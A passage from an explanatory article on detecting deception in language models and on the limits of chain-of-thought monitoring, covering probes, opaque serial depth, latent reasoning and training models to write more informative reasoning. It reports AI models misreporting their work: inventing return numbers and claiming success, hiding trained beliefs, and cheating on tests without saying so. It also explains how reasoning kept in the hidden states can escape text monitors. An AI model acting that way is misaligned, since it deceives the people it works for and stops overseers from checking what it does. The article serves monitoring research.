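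Even then, the probe may have flagged the right word only because it detects when the model repeats the user's claim, whether or not the claim is true. About 29 per cent of the candid training replies agreed with a professor who was right, which should make the probe less likely to rely on repetition. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't test the probes on those replies separately, and they list this as a limitation.

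An intervention can test whether the model uses what the probe detects. Bajwa and Poesio added probe directions to the hidden states of honest transcripts and asked the model whether the assistant had been deceptive. They measured

(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻),

where D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". D⁻ is the average for honest transcripts, D⁺ the average for deceptive ones, and D* the average for honest ones after the change. A result of 1 means that the change moved the model's judgement all the way from honest to deceptive.

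The direction behind the heatmap scored only 0.13 on texts like the training data, even at twice the strength needed to turn the average honest hidden state into the average deceptive one. A direction calculated by subtracting one average from the other scored 1.53. On AI Liar, the heatmap's direction moved the model's judgement slightly the wrong way, and neither direction had much effect on how deceptive the model's own answers were.

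These interventions changed every token of the transcript in five layers at once, so they don't test the effect of any single highlighted word. To test one, a researcher could copy the hidden state at "Pluto" from the honest run into the deceptive one and check whether the model becomes more likely to finish the sentence truthfully. Repeating this for every other word would show whether the reddest words have the largest effect.

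Labeled spans of text provide a third kind of evidence. If people mark the exact claims that the record contradicts, researchers can measure how often high scores fall inside the marked spans. Omissions would need different labels, such as a mark where an honest report would have mentioned the missing fact.

### Invented names and facts

Highlighting works best when the error is a specific name, date or citation. Suppose a model writes, "Dr Helena Marsh proved this in 1987", and no such person exists. A fact-checker can mark the name without knowing what the model believed or intended.

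*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses labels of this kind to train its probes. An entity is labelled hallucinated if the evidence doesn't support it or is insufficient, and supported otherwise. Every token in a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, while tokens in supported entities and in the surrounding text get 0. The detector gives each token a probability, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

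An instruction-pair probe learns to give a high score to "The" as well as "whale" if the prompt was deceptive. The entity detector learns to keep scores low outside the invented name, which makes its heatmap much easier to interpret.

The detector still locates the whole name rather than a particular token. The entity's score is the maximum of its tokens' scores, so a high score could come from "Dr", "Helena" or "Marsh". The last token is a plausible source, since information about a name often gathers there. The warning also comes slightly late, after the model has chosen the token.

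Whole claims are harder to mark than entities. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that entities have clearer boundaries, while a system often has to extract assertions after the model has finished the sentence. In "Marie Curie was born in Vienna", the person and the city are both real. A fact-checker could mark "Vienna", but the error is in the relation between them.

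An invented name isn't necessarily deceptive either, because the model may not know that it is wrong. But invention and deception can overlap. In one *AgentDecept* run, GLM 5.3 FlashX returned nothing to Amazon but made up return numbers and reported success. An entity detector might flag the invented numbers, but that wouldn't show whether the model meant to mislead. The detector would have nothing to flag in Claude's report about Spotify.

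### Token confidence is an unreliable sign of deception

One might expect a model to be less sure of its words when it lies. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in a response:

C = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. They used another model to judge which responses were deceptive.

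Low token confidence was a fairly weak sign of deception in Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash. On one benchmark, it was a better sign in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B than the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, but that result rests on only 33 deceptive responses. The difference between token confidence and the confidence the models stated in words also had no consistent direction. A monitor therefore could not look for the same pattern in every model.

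This isn't surprising, because a token's probability depends on how predictable the wording is, and a lie can be worded more predictably than a true statement. The main measure also averages over the whole response, including the reasoning, so it could miss a brief change at one false word.

Asking about the whole answer worked better. Asad and colleagues had each model rate how likely its answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend that answer. When nobody had told the models to give false answers, low correctness ratings identified deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.884 for Qwen and 0.716 and 0.825 for GLM. Deceptive answers often received higher ratings for defensibility than for correctness.

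Ratings can fail too. Some models were trained to give false answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true, at 0.844 and 0.866 on average. For one of them, neither the ratings nor token confidence distinguished false answers from true ones much better than chance. Such a model may have come to believe its false answers, in which case they are not lies.

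### Is the text deceptive at all?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector, because it is hard to establish what a model believes and wants. If a text is mislabeled, any labels its tokens get from it are wrong too.

A model may give a false answer without trying to deceive anyone. If it was trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may do so by reflex, as an opossum plays dead. It may also be playing a role. When a MASK prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, the model replied with stage directions, as if writing fiction. The insider trading test used for the Apollo probe has a similar problem, since the model has to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

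A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt really changed Gemini's view of itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

It can be unclear whether an answer is deceptive even when it's clear which token would carry the deception. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, which looks like a lie in one token. But it often went on to explain that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it probably wasn't trying to fool anyone.

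This example comes from an early version of Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025); a later version is less heavy-handed. The benchmark responds to the labelling problem by testing for lies instead of strategic deception. A model lies if it says something it believes to be false, so researchers have to establish its beliefs but not its aims. They usually do this by asking the model the same question in another setting, but Smith and colleagues object that its beliefs may differ between settings.

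Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show how much the meaning of a deception score can depend on the kind of lie. They trained probes to tell fabrications from true statements and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one test set, models deny knowing how to do something dangerous when they do know. Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set, far below chance, so they usually gave the honest answers higher deception scores than the lies, and a heatmap of those scores would mostly highlight the honest answers.

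Reversing the scores wouldn't solve the problem, because it would raise the simplest probe's result on these denials from 0.13 to 0.87 but lower its result on lies about the model's identity from 0.84 to 0.16. Moustafa and colleagues argue that the model represents these denials and outright fabrications in opposite ways, though they think differences between their training and test data also contributed. Cooney and colleagues found some wrong labels in tests of this type, which makes the result harder to interpret.

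Cooney and colleagues address the labelling problem with models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. These models mention the belief in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. They also tested whether the belief affected the models' behaviour on new tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. When trained to hide a gender belief, the older Qwen model acted on it in 60 per cent of new cases and the newer one in 78 per cent.

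They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | The average over the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.52 |
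| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no probabilities for 50 later questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The "yes" or "no" after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

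The Did-You-Lie probe kept more of its accuracy than the other activation probe. It reads a single token in the model's reply to a later question, and none of the tokens in the lie itself. A high score can help identify a lie in the previous message, but it doesn't show which words were false.

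## What does a token-by-token monitor miss when reasoning is not written down?

A monitor that reads only the text misses any reasoning the model completes inside its hidden states. Recent models can do far more of this than earlier ones, so a harmless-looking transcript is weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago. Text monitors still catch a lot, because very long reasoning seems to need written steps.

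### The words and the vectors at the same positions

A token-by-token monitor can read either the text or the hidden states at each token position. A text monitor is usually a second language model that checks the chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan, while a hidden-state monitor is usually a probe. When Llama-3-8B answers "42 + 20 − 15 =" in one step, the text monitor has only the question and the answer, but a probe at the equals sign could find the answer several layers before the model writes it. If the model first writes "42 + 20 = 62", both monitors can find the intermediate result.

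The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. When reasoning is not written down, a probe can recover only part of this monitorability. A probe detects only the property it was trained on, whereas a language model that reads a chain of thought can flag a bad plan that nobody anticipated. Researchers also often need written reasoning to label a probe's training examples, and in this case they don't have it.

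### How much computation fits between two tokens?

Attention carries information only upwards through the layers. A head in layer 20 reads what other positions held after layer 19, not after layer 30. A chain of steps inside the hidden states therefore can't pass through more layers than the model has, however long the text is. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes an input to the next run.

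*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written reasoning. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than this has to go through the text.

A model's depth limits only calculations that the model can't rearrange to run in parallel. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 employees and their managers, and asks who is 30 levels above Ann. A model with 20 layers that moves up one level per layer has to write down at least one name on the way. But the model could instead start by finding, at each employee's position, that person's manager's manager, then combine two such results to cover four levels, then eight. Five rounds would cover 32 levels. In a decoder, this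 works only if the list is in a suitable order, because each position can draw only on earlier ones.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter way to measure depth. They count steps in a circuit whose gates each combine two numbers into one. In Redwood Research's web version, the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

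D = L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of a hidden state, n is the number of tokens and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add numbers in pairs. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds, since each round halves how many are left.

For a model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 entries and a text of 131,072 tokens, D is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624. Doubling the length of the hidden states adds only 128, and doubling the length of the text adds 32, but doubling the number of layers doubles D. Models can therefore become much larger without becoming much deeper. Among open models with written reasoning, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years.

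A low depth on this measure limits how much a model can do between written tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand those tokens. Redwood Research counts written tokens as interpretable if the model learned them by imitating human text and its developers haven't given them a new kind of content. The tokens still count as interpretable even if later training makes the reasoning unreadable in practice.

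### Loops and latent reasoning

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 32-layer model above went through all its layers four times, its depth would rise from 2,624 to about 10,500, with no extra text for a monitor to read. Looping makes extra depth easy to add, though it doesn't have to add any, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. Redwood Research estimates that even doubling the depth would equal years of ordinary growth.

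Latent reasoning lets a model do even more reasoning without writing it down. In Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. A hidden state can hold thousands of times as much information as a token, and the model can repeat this step many times. With 100 latent steps, the depth of the example model would be about 262,000. Redwood Research notes that the calculation is the same if the model also writes tokens alongside its latent steps, because a long path through the hidden states still exists. A monitor could then read a fluent chain of thought that omits most of the reasoning.

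A probe could still read the vectors in both designs, but token-level explanations would be harder to make. A heatmap colours words, and a purely latent step has none. In a looped model, each word would have several hidden states for the same layer, one per loop, and a probe trained on the first loop might not work on the fourth.

### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

Depth sets only an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, so researchers also test what models can do when they can't write their reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this ability and other properties in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

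The institute gave models maths problems and estimated how long each one would take a strong competition student. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model tested earlier had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also called *Think Fast*, used a wider range of tasks, with 43 benchmarks in the original study. Researchers estimated how long people typically take over each task, then found the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

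*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 of these benchmarks and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and a time horizon is hard to estimate when a model rarely fails. Even so, Astra is well ahead of the forecast in *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026 and predicted that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

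Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in a row, such as puzzles and look-ups where each answer leads to the next question. These are the tasks where written reasoning should matter most.

But not all of a student's 40 minutes is serial reasoning. The student spends some of it writing, recalling theorems and trying ideas one by one, whereas a model can recall a theorem at once and may try several ideas in parallel. We therefore can't infer from a time horizon how many consecutive steps the model takes. It does show how difficult a problem must be before we can expect the model to write any working for a text monitor to check.

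### Why unwritten reasoning is growing

Astra's architecture may partly explain its lower monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

Ordinary progress in training could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two indirect measures through the stages of a model's development: how well the model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can change what it writes in a chain of thought on request, called controllability. Some architecture changes and lower perplexity after pretraining improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on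 text from other models could increase controllability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where wₜ is the token at position t. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining exists to lower this number. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without written reasoning after further training.

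This makes sense, because people leave out a lot of their working when they write. If a textbook gives a problem followed by just the answer, a model has to work out the answer internally to predict it well. The evidence is partly correlational, and models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways. But if the relationship holds, making better models would increase unwritten reasoning, even without loops or latent steps. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they improve.

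### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Reasoning can also disappear from the text because training discourages a model from writing it. Suppose developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also reaches its written reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 95 and mentions only 40. (These numbers are invented.)

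Even a monitor that recognised every mention of a shortcut could catch at most 90 per cent of shortcuts before the change and 42 per cent after it. Scoring sentences or whole traces instead of tokens, or pooling the scores differently, wouldn't raise those limits, because the monitor still couldn't find a mention that the model didn't write. Worse, anyone who used mentions to count shortcuts would think that their number had fallen by more than half, although the model was taking only 5 per cent fewer.

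A model can stop describing a shortcut without intending to hide it. Training makes penalised text less likely, and the model can often take the shortcut without describing it. Dropping the description may be easier to learn than solving the task properly. The shortcut may still be visible in the result, for example in code that handles only the test cases, and a probe might detect it in the hidden states.

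Such damage isn't inevitable. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but found that it had accidentally done so while training some models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The effect probably depends on how strong the penalty is, how long it lasts and what it targets.

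### Why reading the text still works

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. Part of their case was the argument from depth, that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the text. They also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

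OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model with little written reasoning. The smaller model can be equally capable and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation overall.

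A chain of thought could still mislead if the model could edit it at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could control their reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

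*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when told to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. Such failures help even a crude monitor that searches for single words. A monitor that reads whole sentences could also catch a model that avoids the word but still describes a chromosome.

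In the March study, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten while a 7-billion-parameter open model learned maths through reinforcement learning. In November, however, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards, so developers can't rely on further training to keep controllability low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in a code within ordinary text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In the UK tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when instructed to, but they struggled to keep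 doing so over tens of thousands of words, as 凤凰网 reports. Text monitors should therefore work better on long, difficult tasks than on harmful acts that need little thought.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for chain zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

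rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output and π is the probability that the model gives to it. On average, this estimates how much information the reasoning adds about the output beyond what the prompt already provides.

Suppose the model that had to choose between the suppliers Alder and Birch outputs the single token "Birch". That token has a probability of 0.9 after the model's own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three other chains for the same prompt. The average of the four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability were the same after every chain, the reasoning would carry no information about the choice and the reward would be zero.

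Two further rules guard against easy ways to raise the reward. The most informative quarter of the chains all get the same reward, so the model gains most by improving the others. The training also penalises the model if the outputs that tend to follow a given chain change. Otherwise, the model could invent a private code in which praise for Birch meant that it was about to choose Alder. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

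The researchers first trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and the combined score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for informative reasoning recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, which this training didn't include, it recovered only 24 per cent.

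A harder test started with a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems without revealing it. The model passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that a text monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other answers that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating (the cheating rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate) fell from about 85 to 17 per cent of all answers. If only the monitor had improved, undetected cheating would have fallen to about 54 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the model cheating less, though the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating.

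In models whose reasoning hadn't been damaged first, the training helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour. The evidence from text and the evidence from hidden states are therefore partly linked. When a model writes down more of what determines its output, the hidden states at those words may also become easier to read.

A chain of thought can predict an output without explaining why the model produced it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which tested an earlier form of this reward, warns that in the extreme, the reward could push a model to repeat its output in the reasoning. For example, "So I recommend Birch" would earn a high reward because it predicts the recommendation almost perfectly. It would also help a monitor stop a bad purchase in time, but it wouldn't reveal that the model chose Birch because the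 prompt mentioned the manager's preference.
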